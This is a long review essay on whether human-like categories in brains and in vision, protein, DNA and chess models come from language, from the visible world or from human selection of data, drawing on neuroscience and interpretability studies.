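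The choice of images may have made these categories easier to find. O’Doherty and colleagues chose the images from a larger set partly because they produced strong and clearly different responses in adult brains. The four visual features also leave out others that animals share, such as the texture of fur or feathers, which could produce part of the match. And the infants did not show every adult pattern. Their responses showed no reliable grouping in a region on the side of the brain that responds to objects in adults, although the signal there was about as clean as in early visual cortex.

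The researchers also compared the infants with the network AlexNet before training, after training with labels, and after contrastive training without them. The trained networks matched the ventral visual cortex better than the untrained one at every age, and the pattern was similar with and without labels. Relative to the label-supervised network, some layers of the self-supervised network fitted infants better than adults. So a network can learn something like the infants' broad categories without being given names for them, and presumably infants can too.

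It is less clear whether the infants had learned these categories. They had only two months of blurry vision with poor colour, and O'Doherty and colleagues suspect that evolution prepares the brain to tell kinds of thing apart and experience then refines this ability. If so, the infant results are good evidence against words as the source of the broad categories, but weaker evidence that a learner without that preparation would find them from visual experience.

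### Children, adults and an early match to CLIP

*Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults* (Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues, 2026) compared vision models with electrical activity recorded from the scalps of 16 eight-year-olds, 11 twelve-year-olds and 20 adults as they looked at 48 pictures of faces, toys, scenes and body parts. The similarities between pictures in CLIP, which was trained with captions, already matched those in the eight-year-olds' recordings. The models trained without captions matched later, and robustly only in adults. This is closer to the reverse of what we would expect if learning words gradually reshaped vision, because a model trained with captions should then match the brain better as children grow up.

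These caption-free models included DINO and DINOv2, but also two models that had learned ImageNet's category names, so the comparison doesn't fully separate models trained with words from those trained without them. One of the two trained on category names was a vision transformer with the same design as CLIP's. Bersch and colleagues removed from CLIP's similarities everything that this model's similarities could predict, and the remainder still correlated with the eight-year-olds' recordings at 0.12.

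Bersch and colleagues then repeated the comparison with matched CLIP and SimCLR networks from the SLIP family. At one intermediate layer, CLIP again matched the children's recordings in ways SimCLR did not. This makes it unlikely that CLIP's larger picture collection explains the whole early match. But the analysis was exploratory, the groups of children were small, and the two networks were trained on different tasks. They say they can't isolate the effect of language.

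CLIP may fit children before the other models do partly because its match was mostly about broad kinds. When the researchers removed similarities due to the four categories and to the difference between animate and inanimate things, CLIP's match fell substantially at every age. Two-month-olds already have some of that broad structure, so the early match could mean that CLIP represents broad kinds especially clearly, not that words produced them in the children. The children's own category structure also roughly doubled in strength by adulthood, while the match to simple properties such as brightness stayed weak. Eight-year-olds have been talking for years, so a study that began before children could speak would be a better test of when words start to matter.

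### Categories that monkeys can learn

*Matching categorical object representations in inferior temporal cortex of man and monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) described category clusters that people and monkeys share in the inferotemporal cortex. People also tend to judge objects as similar when those objects produce similar responses in the human region, as Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) found in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*. Monkeys and people find much the same pictures easy or hard to recognise. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior* reported that picture-by-picture performance correlated with people's at 0.77 for macaques and 0.73 for marmosets, which are much smaller monkeys.

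Recognising an object is different from grouping it with others, however. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, tested grouping more directly by teaching monkeys to sort pictures into two categories and then giving them new ones. The new pictures help show which rule the monkeys learned, because several rules can fit the training pictures. In an example from Wang (2026), *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a learner has seen a flamingo go in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be bird or fish, pink or grey, or flies or swims. A penguin separates the first rule from the last, because it is a bird that swims but can't fly. This is Goodman's "grue" problem again, but here an experiment can test which rule the learner prefers.

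Three macaques completed more than ten of these tasks in about 315,000 trials. They learned common distinctions, such as animate or inanimate, in two to three days, and applied them to kinds of object they had not seen in training. When the researchers instead assigned pictures or kinds of object to two groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and did poorly on new pictures. The monkeys evidently preferred the common groups to random ones, which are just as good by Watanabe's count, and they had no words to guide that preference. The feedback in training worked like a label, but it can't explain why one set of labels was so much easier to learn than another.

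The monkeys also sorted indoor from outdoor scenes and physically large from small objects, but they failed to sort Eastern from Western cultural objects, which people did well. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' behaviour was most like that of networks trained without captions, while people's was most like that of image-text models. This fits the idea that words, or the cultural knowledge that comes with them, add categories to those that vision already supplies. But people have also spent their lives among these cultural objects, so the result doesn't show that words made the difference. Wang asks whether monkeys with richer experience could learn the cultural rule too. A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues pointed out that even where monkeys and people both succeed, they may not be using the same rule. A monkey could separate animals from objects by their outlines or surfaces without any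 concept of being alive.

### Do models trained with words fit macaque brains?

Image-text and text-only models can predict activity in the human visual cortex, and some researchers have taken this as evidence that language shapes how people see. *Is visual cortex really “language-aligned”?* (Conwell, MacMahon and colleagues, 2024) proposed a check called the "monkey razor": if the same models predict brain activity equally well in animals without language, their success in people isn't evidence that language shapes human vision.

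The study used 1,000 photographs that four people had viewed in an MRI scanner and six macaques had viewed with electrodes in their visual cortex. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of the study, describes 13 self-supervised models, ten image-text models and 16 language models. The language models received only captions, an average of five per photograph. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual brain responses.

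| Brain region | Self-supervised | Image-text | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaques, inferotemporal cortex | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| People, early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque, early visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

The text-only models predicted responses well in the high-level visual regions of both species and poorly in the early ones, as expected, because captions leave out most of the edges and positions that early visual cortex responds to. Since macaques have never read captions, the captions must predict the animals' responses because they describe what is in the photographs.

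Text-only models fell further behind in macaques (by 0.103) than in people (by 0.033), so language may add something in people. To test this, Conwell and colleagues predicted the human responses from the macaque recordings, the best self-supervised model and the best language model together. Of the variance that the three could explain, 67% was shared between the macaques and at least one of the models. The self-supervised model alone accounted for 18.4% and the language model alone for 14.6%. If language were the main difference between the species, the language model should have accounted for more than the self-supervised model.

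The razor removes an argument for the influence of language, but it doesn't prove that language has none. The 14.6% remains, and the language models did slightly better towards the front and sides of the region, including in an area that responds to bodies. Conwell and colleagues suggest that this area may represent relations between bodies and objects in a way that is partly unique to people.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Learns to Speak*, reached a different conclusion from a similar comparison. They too showed people and macaques the same natural images, recording responses with functional MRI in people and electrodes in macaques. Both species responded to the same core visual features. But CLIP and the uses of objects as tools better predicted the human responses, while the macaque responses were closer to low-level image statistics and to MoCo, a contrastive model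 trained on images alone. CLIP's advantage in people was smaller for animate things and absent in the part of the cortex that responds to faces. Wen and colleagues conclude that language and action have retuned human vision during evolution.

The two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. In Conwell and colleagues' table, image-text models score the same as self-supervised models in people and 0.026 lower in macaques. This difference between species is in the same direction as the one Wen and colleagues found, although the uncertainty on the macaque scores is several times larger than the gap. Unlike Wen and colleagues, Conwell and colleagues found no advantage for image-text models in people, but they averaged over many models and used fitted maps, which may have hidden one. Wen and colleagues compared CLIP with MoCo and don't mention matching the two models' training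 images. Their conference abstract also gives no sample sizes or scores, so the size of the species difference is hard to judge.

A difference in training pictures would probably help CLIP in both species, so it can't easily explain why only the human data favoured CLIP. A difference in experience might explain it. Conwell and colleagues note that their macaques had seen far less variety than people have, and an animal that has never used a hammer may have no reason to represent it as a tool. This would also fit the smaller advantage for animate things. The recording methods also differ. Conwell and colleagues' main macaque scores cover only the first 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, whereas functional MRI is slow enough to include signals that return to the visual cortex from other brain areas. If language affects vision through such signals, the macaque scores could miss equivalent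 signals.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* describes each of 162 models by a set of dimensions and measures how often those dimensions recur in other models. Models whose dimensions recurred more often also tended to predict the macaque inferotemporal cortex better, with a correlation of 0.74. This would be expected on the visible-world view if the models and the macaques had all picked up the same structure from what they saw.

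Mice are less useful for this question. Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, found that contrastive networks predicted the mouse visual cortex better than label-supervised ones. AlexNet scored 41.3% when trained without labels and 37.3% with them. Earlier work on primates had found the two kinds of training about equal. But the contrastive AlexNet was much worse than the supervised one at recognising ImageNet's categories (16% correct against 36%), and the best match to the mouse cortex came from its first four layers alone. The mouse cortex seems to support general-purpose vision at low resolution, so a network can fit it well without having anything like human categories.

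### Stroke patients and the link between vision and language

Every brain comparison so far has tested different models against the same intact brains. In these comparisons, CLIP may fit better because its captions capture something that isn't itself verbal. For example, a hammer and a hand are related in sentences, but also in what people see and do. Haoyang Chen, Bo Liu and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this problem in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* by comparing people whose visual and language areas differed in how well they were connected.

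The first test was whether CLIP had an advantage in healthy people. It compared three ResNet-50 networks: CLIP's image encoder, a label-supervised network, and MoCo. The brain recordings came from four groups.

| People | Pictures | Task in the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 26 hearing adults | 95 animals and objects | Name them aloud |
| 32 deaf adults | The same 95 | Name them in sign language |
| 33 hearing adults | 14 fruits and vegetables, in grey | Judge whether each is usually red |
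| 3 hearing adults | 720 objects from THINGS | Spot an occasional artificial image |

In all four groups, CLIP's similarities explained part of the responses in the ventral visual cortex that neither of the other networks could. The label-supervised network explained part of the responses that MoCo could not in three of the groups, but not in the one that saw fruits and vegetables. Deaf and hearing people showed about the same effects, so hearing speech doesn't seem to matter. CLIP's extra contribution was stronger on the left side of the brain, where most people's language areas are, in the three larger groups but not in the three people who saw the THINGS pictures. Two of the tasks required people to name the pictures, which might have made their responses more like CLIP's, but CLIP also made an extra contribution in the THINGS task, which did not require naming.

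The 33 stroke patients did the fruit and vegetable task at least three months after their strokes. Their visual cortex was largely undamaged, and they did the task almost as well as healthy people (90% correct against 92%). Their strokes had damaged nerve fibres in the brain to different degrees. Chen and colleagues measured this damage in the connections between the visual cortex and six language areas, using a type of MRI that tracks how water moves along nerve fibres. Water moves less consistently in one direction where fibres are damaged.

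The connection to the left angular gyrus, an area that combines information from language and the senses, stood out. The table shows the correlation between the condition of a connection and how well each network fitted the patient's visual cortex, controlling for total injury size. The bottom row uses a CLIP network and a SimCLR network trained on the same 15 million pictures.

| Network's own contribution | Connection to left angular gyrus | Connection to right angular gyrus |
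|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| MoCo | −0.51 | 0.12 |
| CLIP beyond SimCLR, same pictures | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The more damaged the left connection was, the worse CLIP fitted the visual cortex and the better MoCo did. CLIP and MoCo showed no such relationship with the right angular gyrus, which also combines information from the senses but is less involved in language. MoCo's relationship with the left connection remained when the researchers controlled for simple properties of the images, so the damaged brains were not just relying on crude visual features.

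The models and pictures were the same for every patient, so this result is evidence about cause. CLIP's larger training set can explain why it fits brains well in general, but it less easily explains why CLIP fits worse when a particular connection is damaged. If the visual cortex received nothing from language areas, damage to that connection should not affect the fit.

The stroke evidence is correlational, and the connection may carry more than language, such as knowledge of how objects feel or what people do with them. Chen and colleagues also didn't correct for testing six connections. In their main test, chance alone would produce a result like the one for the left angular gyrus about 2% of the time. Across six independent tests, chance would produce at least one such result about 11% of the time. A separate search across the whole brain found the same area, which gives the result some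 support, but it used the same 33 people.

The evidence is weaker when CLIP and SimCLR are trained on matched pictures. Among healthy people, CLIP's advantage was then significant in only two of the four groups and no longer favoured the left side. In the patients, the correlation for the left connection persisted (0.34) and the one for the right was 0.18, but with 33 people that difference means little. Chen and colleagues argue that training on only 15 million pictures disadvantages CLIP because it needs more data to do well. They also note that when Aria Wang and colleagues matched the training pictures in their earlier study, CLIP's advantage shrank and remained mainly in areas that respond to bodies and faces. That is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues, who found no advantage in face-selective cortex.

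Even if the effect is real, it doesn't establish where the categories came from. The test used only fourteen fruits and vegetables, which make 91 pairs within one broad kind, so the patients' results don't show whether people need language to separate animals from tools. The task also required people to remember a colour they couldn't see, which may draw on language more than looking does. And the patients had all learned their categories with words long before the stroke. Chen and colleagues suggest that language areas may influence the visual cortex while someone is looking, or that the visual cortex reorganises itself in the months after losing its connection to them. Either would mean that words still affect adult vision, but not that someone who had never had words would lack the categories.

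### Speakers of different languages

Another test is to compare people who speak different languages, so that vocabulary varies but species and age don't. In *Knowing versus Naming*, Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues (1999) asked speakers of English, Mandarin and Spanish to name 60 common containers, such as bottles and jars, and to sort them by similarity. The languages divided the containers quite differently, and a group with one name in one language could have several in another. But the speakers agreed closely about which containers were similar. If names determined similarity, the similarity judgments should have differed about as much as the names did.

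Containers are a hard test of the visible-world view because people make them, and names for man-made things vary a good deal. Birds are an easier test. In *Agreement Between Biological Classification Systems Is Not Dependent on Cultural Transmission* (1987), the anthropologist James Boster had American students sort preserved South American birds they didn't know. Their groupings resembled both scientific classification and the groupings in the bird names of the Aguaruna and Huambisa, two peoples of the Peruvian Amazon. The students had never learned these names, so they could not have got their groupings from them.

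Chen and colleagues' recordings contain a similar hint. Most of their participants used Mandarin or Chinese Sign Language. CLIP learned mostly from English captions, yet it still explained some activity in their visual cortex that the other networks did not. What CLIP shares with those brains is therefore unlikely to depend on how English in particular categorizes things.

Colour is the usual counterexample, because some studies have found that colour words affect how people tell shades apart. But Chen and colleagues note that other researchers have challenged how robust these effects are, and that it is unclear whether they arise in seeing or at a later stage. The agreement about containers and birds is also limited as evidence about words in general, because everyone involved had a language, and languages may share broad distinctions even when they differ over bottles and jars.

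## What happens when a model learns from non-human data?

Many networks now learn from data that hardly anyone sees in daily life, such as satellite images or raw DNA. Data can be called "non-human" in several senses. It may come without human words, like ImageNet's pictures with the labels removed. It may be data that nobody selected, like footage from a camera left running. Or it may record things people don't ordinarily perceive, like the order of the chemical units in a genome. Data can be non-human in one of these senses but not the others. DINO learned without words, but from pictures that people had chosen. People can't see a genome's sequence, but a genome is only in a training set because biologists decided to sequence it.

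The three views predict different things for each kind of data:

| Data | If categories come from words | If they come from the world | If they come from people's choice of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No words | Weaker match, mostly at the fine level | Little change | Little change |
| No human selection | No further loss once the words are gone | Little change, if the data are varied enough | Weaker match |
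| Things people don't perceive | No match, except by chance | Categories suited to the new subject, including any that scientists have found there | Weak match, except where scientists' concepts guided the selection |

"Human-like" means something different for things people don't perceive. People have no everyday categories for stretches of DNA, so researchers can only compare a model's categories with those that biologists worked out using instruments and statistics. A model could match those categories without grouping anything the way people group what they see.

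### Everyday, satellite and cell images

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained the same network from scratch three times, each on a different kind of image, to find out how much the kind matters. Each version had 24 layers and 300 million adjustable settings. All three used DINOv3's method, without labels or captions, and trained on ten million images for the same number of steps. One version learned from a random sample of DINOv3's usual curated pictures, another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images in which fluorescence reveals parts of cells.

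The researchers compared each network with functional MRI recordings from eight people, who each viewed 10,000 everyday scenes, and with the MEG recordings from THINGS-data. They calculated three scores. The encoding score is the usual correlation between predicted and actual brain responses. The spatial score measures whether later layers best predict regions further from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The temporal score measures whether later layers best predict later responses.

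The network trained on everyday pictures came first on all three scores. It also predicted responses better in every brain region studied, from V1 to Brodmann area 45 in the prefrontal cortex, whereas the 2025 version of the study by Raugel and colleagues reported this advantage in most regions. But training on satellite or cell images also raised all three scores above those of an untrained network. Raugel and colleagues take this to mean that very different kinds of images share simple statistics, which are enough to produce a partial match with early visual areas.

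The labels view gives little reason to expect a difference between three networks that all learned without labels, so something besides words must matter for the match. Text visible in the everyday pictures is a possible exception, although Gjølbye and colleagues found an effect of such text only in much larger DINOv3 models. The choice-of-images view predicted the result, but so did the visible-world view, because the satellite and cell images show different parts of the world. The satellite images were sampled at random from a large archive, so no photographer had framed them, but they also show everything from above. The experiment can't separate the effects of the missing framing and the unfamiliar viewpoint. Ground-level pictures taken at random moments and angles would help separate them.

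The test also favours the best-scoring network, because the brain recordings were responses to everyday photographs, which resemble that network's training pictures and not the others'. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recording people's responses to images that are not human-centred. Responses from professional satellite image analysts would be especially useful, since they have practice with both kinds of image.

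It is also unclear whether the advantage has much to do with categories. V1 responds mainly to edges and their positions, and the network trained on everyday pictures was ahead there too, so at least part of its advantage must come from simpler features. Seven other trained models, including CLIP, a label-supervised transformer and a masked autoencoder, scored about the same as DINOv3. The masked autoencoder did about as well as CLIP on these measures but matched people much worse in Takahashi and colleagues' tests, so the measures can't be very sensitive to human-like categories.

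The overall scores were also low. For the full DINOv3, which has seven billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion images, the encoding score averaged 0.09 across the brain, compared with 0.03 before training, and reached 0.45 at the best-predicted point. DINOv3 generally took longer to reach half its final score in regions further from V1, with a correlation of 0.91 between distance and time. Ten million images may therefore be too few to show what a network could eventually learn from satellite or microscope data.

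### Biological units in protein and DNA models

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by guessing hidden amino acids in these chains. Its training data contain no descriptions of what any protein does. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) tested whether one such model, ESM-2, nevertheless represents units that biologists recognise.

A single entry in a network's representation often responds to several unrelated things. Simon and Zou therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each representation x as a sum of features:

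$$x \approx b + \sum_{i} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here b is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction for feature i, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps most $f_i$ at zero, so a few features account for each amino acid. The smallest version of ESM-2 represents an amino acid with 320 numbers per layer, and the autoencoder turned these into 10,240 features.

Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists mark things like binding sites on protein sequences. They scored each match by combining precision P and recall R:

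$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that fall inside regions with the concept. Recall would normally be the share of positions in those regions where the feature is active, but this penalises narrow features. One feature was active at two positions in every example of a certain enzyme region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was 1 and its ordinary recall was 0.011, for an F₁ of 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted the share of regions in which a feature was active at all, which raised this feature's recall and F₁ to 1. They counted an F₁ above 0.5 as a match.

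| What they compared with Swiss-Prot | Most matches in any layer | Most concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Single entries of the representation | 46 | 15 |
| Sparse features after shuffling ESM-2's settings | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled network still had hundreds of features for single kinds of amino acid, which are present in the input, but features for more complex biological units appeared only with training. More capable models also seem to learn more of these units. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same method and matched 233 of 476 concepts in a three-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, but only 72 or 95 in the eight-million-parameter version, depending on the type of autoencoder.

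DNA models give similar results. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, curated from all domains of life. The model developed features for the boundaries between exons (the parts of a gene that cells keep when they make a protein) and introns (the parts they cut out), for the sites where regulatory proteins attach, and for parts of a protein's structure. The exon and intron features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

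Another Evo 2 feature responds to prophages, viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. The feature is also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a sort of immune memory, but it stayed active when the researchers replaced those pieces with scrambled sequences. It may therefore stand for something like "viral DNA, or whatever sits where a bacterium stores viral DNA", like the state in Fodor's puzzle that responds to dogs and badly lit horses. So a feature can differ from a human concept even when it matches the concept on nearly all natural examples.

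These results are hard to explain if human-like categories come from words, because neither model was given any. They fit the idea that the categories are already present in the data. But biologists and the models also learned from much the same data. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, researchers identify a motif, a short pattern with a function, by aligning the sequences of protein regions that share the function and looking for what they have in common. Finding recurring patterns also helps a model predict hidden amino acids, so some agreement is unsurprising. It would be more impressive if the biologists had reached their concepts without looking at sequences.

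### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It received the rules but no human games or commentary. Its data were still about a game that people invented and know very well.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's network represented concepts that human players use, such as king safety and material (the total value of each side's pieces). They took scores for many of these concepts from Stockfish, a chess program with human-written evaluation rules. They then fitted linear maps to predict the scores from each layer of the network at different points in training, a method called probing.

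Probing can find a concept that a network never uses. If a network represents a dog, a wolf and a chair as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a linear map can pick out any of the groups Watanabe counted. For example, adding the first and last entries gives 1 for the dog and the chair and 0 for the wolf. A probe therefore has to work on new examples, and its result is more informative if the concept is easier to read from the trained network than from the raw input.

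McGrath and colleagues found that many human concepts became easier to read from AlphaZero as it trained, most of them during a fairly short early period. They also estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's prediction of who would win. These estimates moved towards the values beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns and a rook about five. Neither the rules nor self-play gave AlphaZero these values, so it must have learned them because they help predict who wins.

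But AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may also have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts by searching its network for directions that separated the moves it chose from worse alternatives it had considered. They kept a direction only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn to play the right moves from positions that illustrated it. To check that the concept was new, they also required patterns from AlphaZero's own games to account for the direction better than patterns from human games did.

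Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated some of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and attempted new positions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves afterwards. With only four people, the size of the effect is uncertain, and practice alone may account for some of it. Still, the result suggests that people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts from examples, without having a word for them. It doesn't show that people could learn most such concepts, because the selection removed any that another network couldn't learn.

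### What a list of human concepts leaves out

Apart from the work of Schut and colleagues, these studies mostly started with a human concept and looked for it in the model. In the Evo 2 study, for instance, the researchers picked a known biological unit and searched for features that were more active in stretches of DNA containing it. This method can find overlap between a model's features and human concepts, but it can't measure how much of what the model learned falls outside those concepts.

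Suppose that researchers test two models with a list of 100 human concepts, and that each match pairs one feature with one concept.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts found, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Features in the model | 100 | 10,000 |
| Features that match nothing on the list | 20 | 9,920 |

Both models score 80%, but 20% of model A's features are unaccounted for, compared with 99.2% of model B's. Adding model B's other features to model A would not change the score.

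Counting the unmatched features doesn't solve the problem, because some may represent human concepts that aren't on the list. In InterPLM, less than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. One of the others responded to a spiral structure that biologists have a name for but that isn't labelled in Swiss-Prot. Some apparent errors were also gaps in the database. For example, a feature for a motif called the Nudix box was active on a protein not labelled with it in Swiss-Prot, but another database confirmed that the protein contained the motif. Human lists can be short because they take a long time to make. By 2025, the main database of one kind of short protein motif contained only about 350.

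The total number of features depends on the autoencoder size that Simon and Zou chose. They made theirs 32 times as large as the representation, which gave it 10,240 features per layer. A larger autoencoder might have split some features into several, which would change the share that matched.

Researchers can show that protein models hold information beyond the attributes biologists already use. *PLM-eXplain* divides the models' representations into one part for those attributes and another for the remaining information. The second part is a list of numbers, though, and researchers can't tell from it how many concepts it contains or whether a biologist would recognise them. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, report features that help to predict a protein's properties but have no known function, and suggest that they may reflect unknown biological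 mechanisms. Without experiments on the proteins themselves, these features could also be quirks of the training data.

### How well people understand the features

Another approach, which doesn't require a list, is to show people a feature and test whether they understand it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) did this for six vision transformers, using sparse autoencoders to extract the features. It analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

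For each feature, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly, maps showing where in each picture it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how similar these descriptions were to one another. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance level, and confidence is participants' own rating out of five.

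| Model | Training | Location | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People understood the features of the self-supervised models less well than those of ViT-B, the label-supervised model of the same size. The same was true of the image-text models, so training without words can't be the main reason. DINOv2's features were the hardest to locate, yet people felt most confident about them. Someone who inspects a model by looking at pictures and naming what they have in common may therefore be wrong without noticing.

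Colin and colleagues suggest that models like DINOv2 and CLIP may perform well partly through "superhuman" features, which are useful but don't make sense to people. Their results point to a simpler explanation for part of the gap, which is that a feature spread across a whole scene may be hard to point to even if it stands for something ordinary, such as "indoors". Features active in a small area of a picture were much easier to understand, and the correlation between how local a model's features were and its location score was 0.91. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2.

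The choice of features may also have favoured the label-supervised models. Colin and colleagues selected the features that mattered most for assigning ImageNet's labels to a set of pictures. Those models had learned to assign labels, so their most important features are likely to correspond to things with names.

*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports that models that matched people's coarse similarity judgments on THINGS also had features that people could locate more easily (a correlation of 0.84), while agreement at the fine level made no clear difference. This could mean that human-like broad categories make a model easier to understand, but the link may depend on how researchers measure similarity to people. With six models, a correlation that high is possible only if ViT-B matched people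 better than DINOv2 did. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2025 comparison, a ViT-B trained on labels did much worse than DINOv2 before re-weighting.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, gives a reason to expect even very different learners to share many concepts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarize almost everything about it that matters at a distance. The hypothesis holds that most of the world can be summarized this way, that human concepts are largely such summaries, and that a wide range of learners will find the same ones. The Platonic representation hypothesis makes a similar claim about neural networks, but Wentworth's is also about people.

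Wentworth and David Lorell later gave a mathematical version. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as pictures of a dog's head and of its tail. Suppose that one learner has a summary S that captures everything connecting the two, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once S is known. Suppose that another learner has a concept C, such as the dog's breed, that either picture alone is enough to identify. For any particular breed c, let p be the probability that C = c given S. The head indicates breed c exactly when the tail does, and the two are independent given S, so

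$$p = P(\text{head indicates } c \text{ and tail indicates } c \mid S) = p \times p$$

The only solutions are 0 and 1, so anyone who knows S knows the breed, even if the first learner has never heard of breeds. If each learner's concept meets both conditions, each concept determines the other, and the learners have the same information in different forms.

Nothing in this argument is specific to words, brains or networks, so it could apply to DNA models as well as to people. But the result depends on how one divides the world into parts. If X₁ contains every other pixel of a photograph of a dog and X₂ contains the rest, the two share nearly all their information, including the dog's exact pose and the pattern on the carpet. A summary of that shared information is far more detailed than a human category. People choose the division for a network when they decide to train it on crops of a certain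 size. Real cases also meet the argument's conditions only approximately, and two systems can have the same information but weight it differently.

The hypothesis predicts findings like the exon features in Evo 2 and the piece values in AlphaZero. But researchers found these by looking for human concepts, so we would also expect them if models shared a few concepts with people and had many that people don't have.

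### Reasons to expect unfamiliar categories

People may have found only a small part of the concepts there are to find. Human concepts suit creatures of a certain size, with particular senses and a limited memory, and a network trained on trillions of base pairs does not have those limits. Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, two protein models could share thousands of concepts that no biologist has ever needed.

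Some of these concepts would probably be easy for people to learn. In InterPLM, three features responded to slightly different parts of the binding site of kinases, a family of enzymes. A biologist who knows the site can understand each feature as a finer division of it. In the toy graph of dogs, wolves and chairs, giving the network more numbers per picture also produced finer divisions. Other categories might cut across every division people use, like "grue", and knowing the human categories would help very little in learning them. Neither sort would appear on a list of human concepts, so probing for the concepts on such a list can't show which sort is more common.

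Comparing models might help researchers decide which unnamed features are worth an experiment. A feature that recurs in several models trained on different data with different methods is more likely to reflect something in the world than one that appears in a single model, which may be an accident of training. Recurrence would still not make the feature understandable.

### Checking a model that has unfamiliar categories

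Suppose inspectors want to know whether a protein-design model can recognise toxins. They could probe it for every toxin motif in a database, and a match would be useful evidence. But if they found none, the model might still recognise toxins by a pattern that isn't in the database. Any safety check that looks only for known dangerous concepts has this problem, and it gets worse as models learn more concepts that people haven't named.

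Interpreting features one at a time is slow. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features for known sources of heat stability in small antibodies, and others that pointed to amino acids not previously linked to stability, but interpreting them still relied heavily on manual work by experts. Simon and Zou automated part of this work by having a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 features and then use its descriptions to predict how active each feature would be on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. The descriptions worked almost as well for features that matched the Swiss-Prot database poorly, so a feature doesn't have to be in a database to be described, though the language model must be able to express its pattern in human terms.

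Researchers can also change a feature and observe what the model does. Collagen, the protein in tendons, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and some of ESM-2's features respond to this pattern. When Simon and Zou strengthened these features at one glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability for the hidden amino acid three positions later. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers changed them. Landau and Keren recommend this kind of evidence because it concerns what the rest of the system uses a feature for. Researchers can gather it without naming the feature, but only if the feature has an effect they can recognise.

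After training an image model, developers can adjust it to group pictures more as people do, as AligNet does using people's similarity judgments. This is much harder for DNA or proteins, because nobody has an intuitive sense of which sequences are alike. Experts could supply judgments, but only about distinctions they already know. A model adjusted to group things as people do may also keep its unfamiliar features and give them less weight, so inspectors may think it is more familiar than it is.
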